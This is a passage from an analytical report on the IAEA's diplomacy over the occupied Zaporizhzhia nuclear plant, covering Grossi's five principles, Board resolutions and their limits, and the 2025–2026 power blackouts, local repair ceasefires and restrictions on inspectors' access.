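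Putin made an agreement harder to reach by declaring the plant Russian property on 5 October, the day before Grossi's meeting in Kyiv. After that, any document Russia signed would have raised the question of whether it was signing as the plant's occupier or as its owner. Ukraine could not accept Russia as the owner, and Russia would probably have refused to sign as the occupier.

Grossi returned to the plant on 29 March 2023, two days after talks with Zelensky in the city of Zaporizhzhia, and met Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, in Kaliningrad on 5 April. By the end of May, the proposal for a zone had, in the agency's word, "evolved" into a set of principles. Grossi had dropped the map and the joint agreement but kept the rules of conduct.

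He had also given up some of what he first asked for. In September 2022 he wanted shelling to stop near the plant as well as on the site, but the principles cover only attacks from or against the plant. He had also wanted back-up power lines restored, but in the principles he asked only that nobody put the power supply at risk and that everybody try to keep it available. Both armies could follow the principles and still fight a few kilometres away.

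### The five principles

Grossi presented the principles to the Security Council on 30 May 2023. The table paraphrases them, and the full text is in his speech, which the IAEA published.

| Principle | What it forbids or requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody attacks the plant or attacks from it. Reactors, spent fuel stores, other critical infrastructure and staff are singled out for protection. | Fighting nearby that is not directed at the plant |
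| 2 | Nobody uses the plant to store or base heavy weapons, meaning multiple rocket launchers, artillery and its ammunition, and tanks, or troops who could attack from it. | Armed guards, mines, and vehicles that are not on the list |
| 3 | Nobody puts off-site power at risk, and all efforts go into keeping it available and secure. | How many power lines the plant should have and who repairs them |
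| 4 | Equipment essential to safe operation has protection from attack and sabotage. | Damage from poor maintenance or a shortage of staff |
| 5 | Nobody does anything that undermines the other four. | What counts as undermining them |

The second principle is the most carefully limited. In September 2024 the agency said its staff were still reporting armed troops and military equipment at the plant. Yet it described the drone attacks of April 2024 as the first violation it had seen of any of the principles since their adoption. Evidently it did not regard the presence of soldiers as a violation in itself. In February 2024 Grossi told the Board that he had found no sign of a breach but, with his team's access limited, could not fully confirm that everyone was complying with the principles.

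The principles do not cover who owns the plant, who should operate it, which regulator is in charge or when Russian forces should leave. Including any of these questions would have reopened the dispute that defeated the plan for the zone. Grossi told the Council that the principles were "to no one's detriment and to everyone's benefit". That is true of a rule against shelling reactors, but Ukraine could reply that rules for a plant under occupation suit the occupier better than a demand to end the occupation.

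Grossi declared the principles "hereby established" without requiring Russia and Ukraine to sign an agreement with each other. He asked both sides to observe them and the Security Council's members to support them. The experts at the plant would report any violations to him, and he would make these public, which was the only penalty he could impose.

### How Russia and Ukraine answered

In the debate that followed, neither government rejected the principles or accepted them without qualification. According to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, International Atomic Energy Agency Director Outlines Five Principles*, Nebenzia said that Grossi's proposals were in line with what Russia had long been doing at the plant, which implied that Russia had nothing to change. He promised an "extremely harsh" response to any Ukrainian attack on the plant, its power lines or Enerhodar, and said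 he hoped the agency would openly condemn Ukraine.

Sergiy Kyslytsya, Ukraine's ambassador, supported Grossi's efforts but doubted that Russia would honour any commitment. He said Russia had about 500 military personnel and 50 heavy weapons at the plant, and kept equipment, munitions and explosives in the turbine buildings of three units. If he was right, Russia was already breaking the second principle when Nebenzia said it was doing what Grossi proposed.

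Kyslytsya wanted three additions: the withdrawal of Russian troops and all other Russian personnel, a guaranteed power supply from Ukrainian-controlled territory, and a humanitarian corridor for rotating managers, operators and repair crews. Grossi might have adopted the last two without settling who owned the plant, although Russia would have had to let in staff chosen by Kyiv. Malta's delegate thought the corridor deserved serious consideration. But adding withdrawal would have turned rules for an occupied plant into terms for ending the occupation.

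Among the other Council members, Britain, France and the United States backed the agency's work and again told Russia to hand the plant back. China supported the principles but said that everything ultimately depended on a political settlement. Brazil made the most practical proposal, which was that Russia and Ukraine should separately confirm to the agency that they intended to observe the principles. This would have given Grossi a commitment from each side without requiring them to deal with each other.

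The Council did not vote. Grossi called the meeting a step in the right direction and said everyone agreed on the need to avoid a nuclear accident. A week later he told the Board that the principles had received "very clear expressions of support". That was a fair description of the Council as a whole, but a less accurate one of Russia and Ukraine, whose armies were fighting around the plant.

### Talks with both sides up to 2026

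Since then Grossi has negotiated mostly about specific problems. He met Likhachev in Dubai in December 2023 and Zelensky in Kyiv on 6 February 2024. The next day he made his fourth visit to the plant to look at its cooling, power supply and staffing. A month later he met Putin again, this time with Likhachev present.

Likhachev became his regular counterpart on the Russian side. Dealing with him is practical because Rosatom has people at the plant and can order repairs or grant access, but it is also awkward because the Board has called for those people to leave.

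Grossi and Likhachev met in Kaliningrad on 10 July 2026, after strikes on the plant and Enerhodar had increased. Kommersant's *Война у запорога* (2026) reported that Likhachev pressed the agency to condemn the attacks publicly. Grossi told reporters afterwards that he would propose specific steps on the remaining problems, including the power supply, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti in *Гросси заявил о готовности предложить конкретные шаги по проблемам ЗАЭС* (2026).

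Ukraine's cooperation matters as much to Grossi as Russia's. Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service reported that Andrii Sybiha, the Ukrainian foreign minister, said after speaking to Grossi in August 2026 that they had agreed to keep coordinating closely on everything to do with the plant. The same month, Russia's Foreign Ministry accused Ukraine of derailing a visit to the plant that Grossi had planned for 20 and 21 August, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Ukraine Derails IAEA Chief's Visit to Zaporozhye Nuclear Power Plant* (2026). That is only Moscow's account, but a trip across the front does need both governments' agreement.

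Grossi usually thanks both sides when they cooperate and consults both when they do not. In June 2026, after a local ceasefire near the plant was violated, he said he had talked to Moscow and Kyiv, RIA Novosti reported. In September he thanked both Russia and Ukraine for a ceasefire that had allowed external power to be restored, according to Sputnik's *Grossi Thanks Russia, Ukraine for Ceasefire to Repair ZNPP Power Supply* (2026). Three weeks later he called the situation "very serious and very fragile" and said the repeated loss of external power was one of the main causes, according to Sputnik's *Zaporozhye Nuclear Plant Teeters on Brink* (2026).

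When both power lines failed on 26 November 2026, the agency again asked Russia and Ukraine for a ceasefire, the Greek news site iefimerida reported. On 5 December Likhachev said that Rosatom was talking to the agency about convoys to bring more fuel to the plant, according to RIA Novosti. He presumably meant diesel for the generators. The next day he said that he and Grossi had provisionally agreed to meet in Russia before the end of December, RIA Novosti reported.

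These talks are about something far more modest than the protection zone. Grossi began by asking two presidents to keep the war away from the plant, and four years later his staff were discussing fuel deliveries. But a fuel convoy needs only a few days of safe passage, and neither side has to say whose plant it is.

### Support from the Board that condemned Russia

The Board has backed Grossi's approach in some of the same resolutions that condemned Russia. On 15 September 2022, two weeks after his team arrived, it deplored Russia's "persistent violent actions" against Ukrainian nuclear sites. In the same resolution, it supported the continued presence of experts at the ZNPP, emphasised the importance of the seven pillars and endorsed his call for a protection zone. The members who voted for the resolution knew that the experts could stay only if Russia let them, and that Russia would have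 to agree to the zone.

A year later the General Conference gave its full support to a "continued and reinforced" mission in the same resolution that called for the plant's return to Ukraine. Most governments that wanted Russia out therefore did not see the mission as a concession to Moscow. They treated condemnation and negotiation as separate tasks and left the negotiation to the Director General.

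The Board did not give Grossi a free hand, and in March 2024 it attached a condition to the five principles. The same resolution called for better access for his experts without specifying who should provide it. Only the plant's Russian-controlled management could, so Grossi had to obtain it himself from the people whose departure the Board was demanding.

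## Whether the resolutions changed anything

Russia has done almost nothing the Board asked of it. The resolutions have had a clearer effect on the agency's staff, who have to carry out the Board's instructions, and may have had some effect on other governments.

### Russia's record

The table sets the Board's main demands against what followed.

| Demand | First made | What followed |
|---|---|---|
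| Cease all actions against and at Ukrainian nuclear sites | March 2022 | Russian troops took the ZNPP the next night. They left Chornobyl at the end of the month. |
| Withdraw military and other personnel from the ZNPP | November 2022 | Russia still holds the plant. |
| Abandon the claim to own the plant | November 2022 | Moscow repeated the claim in March 2025. |
| Return the plant under its Ukrainian licence | March 2024 | Russia's regulator issues its own licences. |
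| Give the agency's experts timely access | March 2024 | The plant's managers have kept some areas closed. |

Only Russia's departure from Chornobyl looks like compliance, and the Board is unlikely to have caused it. Russia was withdrawing its troops from all of northern Ukraine at the time, after failing to take Kyiv.

From September 2022 the Board repeatedly acknowledged in its resolutions that Russia "has not heeded" its earlier calls. Its November 2022 resolution cited Grossi's assessment that all seven pillars had been compromised at the plant. Sixteen months later the Board put the number at six of the seven, "either fully or partially". This change is too small to read much into, and nothing connects it with the Board's demands.

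The Board's condemnation of Russia in its September 2022 resolution did not deter Russia from going further. Putin declared the plant Russian property less than three weeks later.

The resolutions on the power grid were no more effective. On 20 January 2026, thirteen months after the first of them, Russian strikes hit several substations critical for nuclear safety and Chornobyl lost all its external power, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine urges suspension of Russia's membership at extraordinary IAEA board meeting*. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine counted 12 complete losses of external power at the ZNPP between the invasion and the end of that month. By 26 November the IAEA's count was 28, which implies 16 more in ten months, after 12 in the first 47. The Board had warned in March that attacks on the plant's power supply directly threatened nuclear safety, but the warning did not protect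 the supply. Not every blackout is evidence of Russian defiance, since fire from either army or a worn-out part can bring down a line.

### Why the Board could not compel Russia

The agency's Statute provides for findings of non-compliance, referral to the UN Security Council and suspension of a member's rights. Its drafters worried mainly that countries might use nuclear assistance for military purposes, and the provisions are poorly suited to a country that seizes another country's power station.

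Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the "recipient State" to correct the breach, and must inform all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment.

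These powers apply to projects the agency assists and to safeguards arrangements. Ukraine's safeguards agreement covers the ZNPP, and Russia is not a party to it. If Russian soldiers kept inspectors away from the fuel, Ukraine would formally be the state failing to meet its obligations. Article XII also lets the agency require health and safety measures, but only in those same projects and arrangements, and the agency's mission at the ZNPP formally assists Ukraine.

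A finding against Russia would do it little harm in any case. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat pointed out in a study of safeguards and sanctions that the specific penalties available to the agency are suspending, ending or withdrawing nuclear assistance. Losing that assistance might hurt a country building its first reactor with the agency's help, but Russia builds reactors for other countries.

In September 2026 the Board used the non-compliance procedure against Iran, which had kept inspectors out of key nuclear sites since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. The Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to ask Grossi to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran has its own safeguards agreement, so the Board could find it in breach. Russia could not stop the referral in Vienna, though it can veto any action the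 Council proposes in response.

The agency could also refer the situation at the ZNPP to the Security Council under Article III without such a finding. But the Council has been discussing the plant since 2022, so a formal notification would give its members no new information, and Russia would still have its veto.

Suspension is the most serious penalty, and Russia cannot veto it. Under Article XIX, the General Conference can suspend the rights of a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement made under it. The Board has to recommend suspension first, and then two-thirds of the Conference members voting have to agree.

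No article of the Statute forbids a member to attack or occupy a nuclear plant. A member automatically loses its vote if it falls two years behind with its contributions, but no equivalent rule covers a member that seizes another's reactors. Ukraine's supporters could still cite the duty of members to fulfil their obligations in good faith, and the Conference's 2009 decision on armed attacks, which treats them as a violation of the Statute. That decision was unanimous, so Russia would have to explain why it no longer applies. These are serious arguments, but a government that wants to avoid the dispute can reasonably say they don't settle the matter.

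The vote count is a smaller obstacle to suspending Russia than it seems. If the 62 states that backed the Conference's 2025 resolution on Ukraine had voted for suspension, blocking it would have taken 32 votes. Only 7 states opposed that resolution, so at least 25 of the 46 that abstained would have had to vote no. Many of them probably would have, since they had declined to support even a recommendation. Some of the 62 might also have hesitated, because suspension would not remove Russian soldiers from Enerhodar and could end the access that Grossi's mission depends on.

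The Board has acted against a member without using the Statute's sanctions before. In 1977 it stopped designating apartheid South Africa for a seat and chose Egypt instead, although South Africa was more advanced in nuclear technology. Russia's standing in nuclear technology would make the same step harder to defend.

Article XVII of the Statute also lets the Board or the Conference ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion to settle the legal question, if the UN General Assembly authorises it. Russia has no veto at any stage. If the judges advised that occupying a plant violates the Statute, governments would find it harder to call suspension legally impossible, though they could still decide that it was unwise.

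### Ukraine's plan to amend the Statute

At the Board's extraordinary meeting on 30 January 2026, Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, raised the possibility of suspending Russia's membership of the Board and said that Ukraine intended to propose amendments to the Statute. He also asked member states to impose sanctions on Rosatom.

Four days later the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told Ukraine's mission in Vienna to submit the proposals to the Secretariat and circulate them among member states, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine initiates amendments to IAEA Statute*. He wanted a "clear mechanism of disqualification" from the agency's decision-making for a state that deliberately undermines nuclear safety. He said that under the current rules the agency "has no response" when such a state keeps exercising its full rights (NV's *Ukraine proposes changes to IAEA statute to limit Russian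 influence*). His account of the problem was fair, but it weakened Shmyhal's suggestion that members could suspend Russia under the existing rules.

An amendment would have a great advantage for Ukraine because, once in force, it would bind every member, and a state that would not accept it could only leave the agency. But after the Conference approved it, about 120 states would have to ratify it, as with the 1999 amendment to enlarge the Board. The 63 states that voted for the Conference's resolution on Ukraine in September 2026 are little more than half that number.

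The record of past amendments is discouraging. According to the IAEA, three amendments to the Statute have taken effect, in 1963, 1973 and 1989, and each changed only the article on the Board. The 1999 amendment was still 52 acceptances short in 2025, even though it would enlarge the Board and give many governments a better chance of a seat. Ukraine's proposal offered them no such benefit, and some may have feared that others would one day use the new rule against them.

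UNN reported that Sybiha raised the proposal with Grossi when they met on 13 February. It seems to have gone no further. Member states must receive the text of an amendment at least 90 days before the Conference considers it, so they would have needed Ukraine's by mid-June for the September session. There is no sign that the Conference voted on the proposal.

### What the resolutions did do

Although the Board cannot give orders to Russia, it can instruct Grossi, and in November 2022 it asked him to report formally and regularly on Ukraine "as long as required". In March 2024 it extended the request to cover his five principles. Grossi was already publishing updates and might have continued without the request, but it makes it harder for him, or a successor, to stop reporting in order to please Moscow.

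The Board mostly confirmed what the Secretariat was already doing about the mission and the plant's ownership. But the Board's refusal to recognise Russia's claim to the plant limits future Directors General. They would have to defy the Board, which appoints them, if they wanted to treat Russia's Rostekhnadzor as the plant's legitimate regulator.

The effect on equipment deliveries is harder to establish. In November 2022 the Board encouraged member states to send Ukraine what it needed, either through the agency or directly. Many have done so, but they may have had other reasons. In March 2026 Australia's alternate representative told the Board that his country had just given another A$10 million to a fund that repairs Ukraine's energy system, for a total of A$40 million (Fox 2026, *Agenda item 7*). He presented the money as a response to Russian strikes and did not mention any request from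 the Board. Ukraine's closest supporters would probably have contributed without the Board's encouragement.

The inspections of electrical substations are the best example of a practical result. Fox said that the Board had mandated them in December 2024 and the General Conference in September 2025. But the Board may have been backing work already under way, since Grossi later said that the agency began monitoring the grid in 2024, and the Board did not adopt its resolution until 12 December of that year. The resolution at least gave the work a formal basis that did not depend on Grossi's initiative.

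In his report to the Board for March 2026, as Fox summarised it, Grossi wrote that attacks over the previous months had made external power less reliable at the working plants as well as at the ZNPP. Every working plant had repeatedly had to reduce output and disconnect from the grid, and both the ZNPP and Chornobyl had lost all off-site power. Fox also quoted Grossi as saying that the strikes on the grid "appear coordinated to maximise disruption", which is unusually pointed for a Director General who avoids naming attackers.

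The strikes of 20 January 2026 prompted the extraordinary meeting ten days later, but the Board had monitoring results as well as news reports to discuss. Davenport reported that Grossi told the Board the grid had clearly deteriorated since 2024. The Dutch ambassador, Peter Potman, said the strikes had brought a nuclear accident to "the very precipice of becoming a reality". The Netherlands and 11 other members asked Grossi for a written assessment before the Board's regular meeting in March. UNN reported that the group included Lithuania, Romania and Japan. Potman said the assessment would help them judge how imminent an accident was.

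By mid-February the agency had decided to expand its monitoring missions, and in March the Board supported them in its second resolution on the grid. Each step gave member states better information and added to Grossi's work. The information may also have helped Ukraine and its donors decide which equipment to replace first, but Russia kept attacking the grid.

### The costs, and the failed resolutions of September 2026

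If the resolutions did only modest good, any harm they did matters more. The most obvious risk was that Russia would retaliate by expelling the agency's experts from the ZNPP, but it has not done so. The American argument that such resolutions hinder peace is harder to test, but Russia has not visibly changed its terms for ending the war because of an IAEA vote.

A more serious charge is that the quarrel has damaged the agency's ordinary business. Russia's mission in Vienna reported an apparent example on the last day of the September 2026 General Conference. According to RIA Novosti, the mission wrote on Telegram that delegations had not agreed on any of the five customary resolutions. The resolutions cover the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, safeguards, nuclear safety, nuclear security and technical cooperation, and set priorities for the Secretariat's work. The mission said the session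 had been about 20 hours shorter than the previous year's, which had run until nearly dawn on Saturday, but that the time saved had not helped.

The Conference adopted the resolution on Ukraine. It also adopted an Egyptian proposal to apply safeguards to all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026). RIA Novosti's headline, that the Conference adopted none of the "five resolutions", could easily give the impression that it adopted nothing. Neither adopted resolution is among the five the Russian mission meant, so both adoptions are compatible with the mission's claim.

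The Russian mission is still the only source for the claim. It is probably true, because every delegation in the hall would have known if it were false, and the mission expressed regret about the outcome. If so, the outcome broke with recent practice. The IAEA's lists of resolutions include the customary texts on safeguards (IAEA, 2024) and nuclear safety (IAEA, 2025).

There is little reason to think the dispute over Ukraine caused the failure. The Conference adopted resolutions on Ukraine in both 2024 and 2025 and still adopted customary texts in those years. The Russian mission did not say what caused the failure and did not mention Ukraine. It would have had good reason to blame the Ukrainian text if that text had been responsible, since Moscow was publicly attacking it the same day.

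Iran is a more likely cause. The conflict had already disrupted the Conference in 2025, when Iran, Russia and China withdrew a draft resolution under American pressure, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Attacks hit Iranian nuclear sites again during a second war in 2026, and the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in the same month as the Conference. During the Conference, Iran called for the United States' membership to be suspended. On the final day, Ulyanov urged the agency to respond to strikes on nuclear facilities, especially those under safeguards, RIA Novosti reported.

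The war in Ukraine may have contributed indirectly to the failure of the resolutions on nuclear safety and security. Delegates would have found it hard to negotiate them without discussing attacks on power plants, and any wording that suited one war could cause disputes over the other. But the resolution on technical cooperation, which has much less to do with attacks, apparently failed too, which suggests a broader breakdown between the delegations.

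A few days later, Ulyanov told TASS that there were alarming signs of an institutional crisis in the agency, according to Life.ru. He may prove right if the customary resolutions fail again. Showing that the resolutions on Ukraine were to blame would still require an account of the negotiations from delegates on more than one side.

### No effect, or an effect on others

The resolutions may have influenced other governments even though Russia refused to leave the ZNPP. Showing that influence would require evidence other than Russia's response.

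Rosatom's business abroad could show whether the resolutions affected other governments. They would have had an effect if a government delayed a contract, or refused to deal with a Rosatom subsidiary involved at the ZNPP, and cited the Board's position in its internal papers. They would also have had an effect if a donor sent equipment because the Board had asked for it. Higher aid from countries that voted yes would prove little, since sympathy for Ukraine could explain both the votes and the aid. It would be more convincing if governments that had previously given no aid gave some soon after a resolution, for the items the agency had listed.

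Russia may also have shown restraint that is hard to detect. Someone with good strike records and a list of the substations the agency inspected could check whether Russia hit those less often than similar substations the agency had not visited. A lower rate could also mean that Ukraine protected the inspected substations better.

Russia says it wants to run the plant, but all six reactors remain shut down. The loss of the reservoir and the repeated blackouts are enough to explain the shutdown, though supporters of the resolutions might credit international pressure. The Board's influence would become visible only if Russia had enough water and reliable power lines and still did not restart a reactor.

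## Whether the mission has made the plant safer

In several respects the ZNPP is in worse condition than when the agency's team arrived in September 2022. It has lost its reservoir and many of its staff, and in 2026 it lost external power more often than in the previous four years combined. Yet its reactors are cold, none has lost cooling and no radioactive material has escaped. The mission deserves some of the credit, mainly because Grossi has persuaded both sides to stop firing while crews repair power lines.

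### The agency's own ratings

In August 2022 Grossi judged all seven of his pillars compromised. By February 2024 the IAEA had lowered the count to six and called the situation at the plant very precarious. In September 2025 the count was still six, but the IAEA called the situation precarious rather than very precarious.

This is weak evidence of progress because the scale is coarse. A pillar can count as partly compromised whether the plant has lost one power line or nine. The plant depended on a single line throughout the three months that the September 2025 report covered, and its longest blackout began three weeks after the report came out.

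Events in 2026 point to a decline in safety. At least four pillars were plainly failing that year: drones attacked staff, the plant again had only one power line, diesel deliveries required negotiation, and much of the radiation monitoring around the site had stopped working. NEI Magazine's *ZNPP grid fragility worsens* reported that more than two-thirds of the off-site monitoring stations appeared not to be transmitting data in July. The plant's managers said the remaining stations were sufficient in principle but acknowledged that the network had less redundancy. The gaps would matter most in an accident, when the authorities would need to know where radioactive material was heading.

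In the *ENSREG WENRA Statement on Ukraine* (March 2026), two associations of European regulators complained of "wilful disregard" of both the seven pillars and the five principles. On 18 November Grossi told the Board that the risks at the plant were still rising, the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported.

### Twenty-eight blackouts

Ten power lines connected the plant to the grid before the war. The agency counts a complete loss of off-site power when none of them is working and the plant has to rely on its diesel generators. It had counted seven such losses by May 2023. The eighth came in December 2023, followed by none for 19 months. The total reached 12 in mid-December 2025 and stayed there until about April 2026. The next 16 losses came in less than eight months, roughly one every two weeks.

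The table lists the losses whose durations are best known. The figures for the shorter ones come mostly from IAEA statements, including *Update 300* (2025), *Update 333* and *Update 348*.

| Loss | Began | Lasted | Reported circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | 2 December 2023 | More than 4 hours | Ended when the 750-kilovolt main line came back |
| 9th | 4 July 2025 | More than 3½ hours | Coincided with air raid alarms |
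| 10th | 23 September 2025 | 30 days | Damage to the last working line |
| 12th | 13 December 2025 | More than 2 hours | Military activity disrupted the national grid |
| 15th | 26 April 2026 | About 1 hour | The last remaining line disconnected |
| 22nd | 14 July 2026 | Briefly | Thunderstorms |
| 26th | 20 August 2026 | 18 days | Military activity north of the Dnipro |
| 28th | 25 November 2026 | Nearly 11 days | Military activity, according to first reports |

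The plant lost off-site power another eight times between June and August 2026. Military activity caused the 21st loss, in early July, according to News On AIR's *IAEA says Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant loses off-site power for 21st time* (2026). Three more followed in the first eight days of August. The 27th came on 8 November, when the plant's management and the agency both announced that the plant was running on generators again, according to The Moscow Times' *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant Relying on Generators Again After Losing Internal Power Supply* (2026).

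Ukrainian sources count one more outage than the agency. In September 2026 the Ukrainian news site h.ua described the outage that began on 20 August as the 27th of the war and the 15th of the year, while the agency called it the 26th of the war. Both counts imply 12 outages by the end of 2025, so the difference must come from an incident in 2026.

The plant lost off-site power so often in 2026 largely because it had no second line. When several lines are in service, a fault on one leaves the others to supply the plant. With only Ferosplavna-1, a 330-kilovolt line that used to be the back-up, any fault cuts off all off-site power, and a thunderstorm can force the plant to rely on its diesel generators. The increase in blackouts therefore does not show that attacks on the lines increased at the same rate. Even a second line would not rule out blackouts. On 13 December 2025 the plant had two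 lines and lost both at once because the grid they connect to was failing.

The number of outages is also a poor guide to the danger, because a month on diesel generators is much riskier than an hour. The three long outages in the table add up to about 59 days. The generators worked in all three, but the plant had to ration diesel in at least two.

In March 2024 Russia said the plant had enough diesel for more than 22 days. In July 2026 the plant told the agency's team it had more than ten days' supply. By early September, after more than two weeks without outside power, it had little more than a week's supply. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the same amount of fuel lasts longer when fewer generators are running. But the plant had got through a month-long blackout the year before, so its need to ration fuel in 2026 suggests that fuel had become harder to deliver.

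During the outage of November 2026, four of the 19 emergency generators started automatically. As part of the rationing, the staff later shut down two of them and turned off the heating on site. They also stopped all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors and kept only the spent fuel pool pumps at Units 1 and 6 running, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). The coolant stayed within its normal temperature limits but was slowly warming, so the staff would have to restart the pumps from time to time.

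Nobody could safely run a recently shut-down reactor this way. By the rough estimate given earlier, the water around the fuel now takes about a day and a half to boil with every pump off, and the plant was using up that margin to save diesel. On 26 November the agency estimated that the available fuel could run two generators for more than ten days. External power returned nine days later.

### Eighteen days in August and September 2026

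The best-documented repair followed the outage of 20 August 2026, when military activity on the northern side of the Dnipro cut Ferosplavna-1, the only power line the plant was relying on. The plant's generators started, and Grossi began asking both governments for a pause in the fighting.

The talks took 16 days. Meanwhile, the generators used so much diesel that staff could run the cooling pumps only intermittently, Grossi told the Board (World Nuclear News, *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*, 2026). According to h.ua, the agency warned that without repairs or more diesel the plant could lose all power within days. Engineers call this a station blackout, in which the grid and the emergency generators both fail and no pump can run.

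The ceasefire took effect on Saturday 5 September. Sappers had to clear mines before Ukrainian technicians could safely reach the damage, and the agency's staff watched both the demining and the repair. The work took three days, and the plant was back on the grid at 19:02 on Monday, drawing 11 megawatts. Its managers put the generators on standby. Grossi said the plant had faced a possible station blackout, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026).

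The repair itself was quick, but most of the outage passed before two governments agreed that a Ukrainian crew could work without being shot at. Energoatom gave joint credit to its engineers and the ceasefire. That is fair, because Grossi could not have repaired the line and the engineers could hardly have worked under fire.

Having agency staff at the repair site probably helped too. They gave each army a neutral witness who could tell the other side that the crew was there only to fix a power line. A mediator with no staff in the area would find that harder to do.

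### The other ceasefires

By 5 December 2026 the agency had arranged nine local ceasefires. The first was in October 2025, three years after the team arrived.

| Ceasefire | Date | Main repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | October to December 2025 | Both remaining lines | Ended the 30-day blackout and gave the plant two lines again |
| 4th | January 2026 | Ferosplavna-1, damaged on 2 January | Back in service on 19 January, cut again on 10 February |
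| 5th | From 27 February 2026 | Back-up supply | Restored by 10 March |
| 6th | June 2026 | The 750-kilovolt Dniprovska line | Repaired, but unusable because of damage at a substation |
| 7th | From 5 September 2026 | Ferosplavna-1 | Ended the 18-day blackout |
| 8th | Autumn 2026 | Not known | Not known |
| 9th | 5 December 2026 | Ferosplavna-1 | Ended the 11-day blackout |

The January and February ceasefires did not end blackouts. IAEA's *Update 338* explains that the plant was still drawing power from its main line in January when its spare line, Ferosplavna-1, failed, and that the repair restored the spare. Three weeks later the spare was down again, reportedly after military activity near a switchyard at the neighbouring thermal power station (IAEA's *Update 341*). The agency then negotiated another ceasefire, which began 17 days after the line failed, according to IAEA's *Update 342*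 (2026). Ukrinform's *IAEA Director General discusses situation at Zaporizhzhia NPP with Svyrydenko* (2026) reported that Grossi told Ukraine's prime minister in March that the ceasefires had made the repair possible.

Repairs that prevent blackouts are arguably more useful than repairs that end them, but they help only as long as the line stays intact. Together, the January and February ceasefires gave the plant a few weeks with two lines. By late April the main line was out of service, leaving only Ferosplavna-1.

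The June ceasefire was the most ambitious and the most disappointing. It was meant to restore the Dniprovska line, which would have ended the plant's dependence on Ferosplavna-1. Arab News' *Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant loses all external power despite ceasefire for repairs* (2026) reported that the plant lost all external power for the 19th time while crews were preparing for the work. Power was back by 13 June, according to the Ukrainian news site iPress. On 26 June the agency announced that crews had repaired a key line and other equipment, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA says repairs completed on key power line at Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant* (2026). But in September Grossi said the second line was still unavailable because of damage at a substation. The agency could negotiate a pause long enough to repair a line, but it could not protect all the equipment the line depended on.

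The eighth ceasefire took place between the September repair and late November, and may have helped end the outage of 8 November. Energoatom reported afterwards that power had returned, but still called the plant's situation "extremely dangerous", according to Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service.

Talks on the ninth ceasefire began as soon as Ferosplavna-1 failed again at 05:28 on 25 November, and the ceasefire took effect ten days later, on 5 December. Crews repaired the line on the northern side of the river that day, and the plant was reconnected at 20:22, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026).

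Two matters from the November talks are still open. The agency is discussing diesel deliveries with both sides, since the generators have run far longer than they were designed to. It also wants an agreement on repairing the Dniprovska line and its substation. The repairs would do more for the plant, because diesel only extends the time it can go without a line. APA's *Grossi* (2026) reports that Grossi also warned in November that the state of Ukraine's grid could increase the risks over the winter.

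### What the team could not see

The plant's managers decide what the agency's experts may inspect, and they have often refused or delayed access to important areas. Around the start of 2024, they kept the team out of the reactor halls of Units 1, 2 and 6 for two weeks. The team also struggled to get into parts of the turbine halls, where the presence of military vehicles was disputed.

The plant's managers have also withheld information. After boron was found in Unit 5's cooling system in November 2023, they told the team they would not investigate the cause immediately, and by the following February they had not told the team of any investigation. The boron might have come from a small leak between two circuits that are supposed to stay separate.

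In 2025 the team repeatedly asked to see a newly built dam that affects the plant's cooling water. The plant's managers refused, citing security. Grossi said access was "essential to assess the cooling water situation", according to the IAEA's *Update 311*. In July 2026 the managers again cited security when they kept the team away from the diesel store for the emergency generators. Drones were attacking Enerhodar at about that time, so the danger may have been real, but the agency had to rely on the managers' word that the store held more than ten days' fuel. Fuel became the main worry shortly afterwards.

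Even when the team gets access, it sometimes arrives too late to establish what happened. In July 2025 the plant took the team to two damaged sites in Enerhodar, where it could confirm the damage but not when it had happened or what had caused it, according to the IAEA's *Update 305* (2025). Fighting also delayed replacement teams that summer. The IAEA told the Board that restrictions on access and information continued to limit its assessment.

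These gaps make the mission's reports of problems more reliable than its reports of no problems. If an inspector reports a leak, there is one, but when the team reports no breach of the five principles, the evidence of a breach may be in a room it could not enter.

### Damage, water and staff

The team had been at the plant for nine months when the Kakhovka dam was destroyed in June 2023. It could not have prevented this, since the dam lies far downstream and was outside its work. The plant's managers had 11 wells dug to replace the lost reservoir. The wells supply enough water for reactors that are shut down, but far too little to run all six. The IAEA's *Update 298* (2025) still listed cooling water and the power supply as reasons why safety remained precarious.

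One of the drones that hit the site on 7 April 2024 left scorch marks on the dome over the Unit 6 reactor. The dome is thick concrete, and the damage was superficial. A strike on an exposed power transformer or diesel tank might have been more dangerous, even if it looked less alarming. In August 2024 a fire badly damaged one of the two cooling towers. The tower was not in use because the reactors were shut down. Responsibility for both events is disputed.

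The site itself then went almost two years without another confirmed hit. *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026) reports that a drone struck a turbine on 30 May 2026 and caused localised damage. The agency called this the first military activity to affect the site directly since April 2024, which implies that it had never classified the cooling tower fire as an attack.

Enerhodar has fared much worse. On 12 July 2026 drones reportedly hurt several people there, including plant workers. Over the next two days further attacks reportedly hit a fire station, homes and a hospital, and a drone attacked a staff vehicle. In August a drone exploded at a bus stop used by people travelling to the plant. One person died and 19 were injured, three seriously, according to the plant. Grossi called endangering staff a clear violation of the seven pillars.

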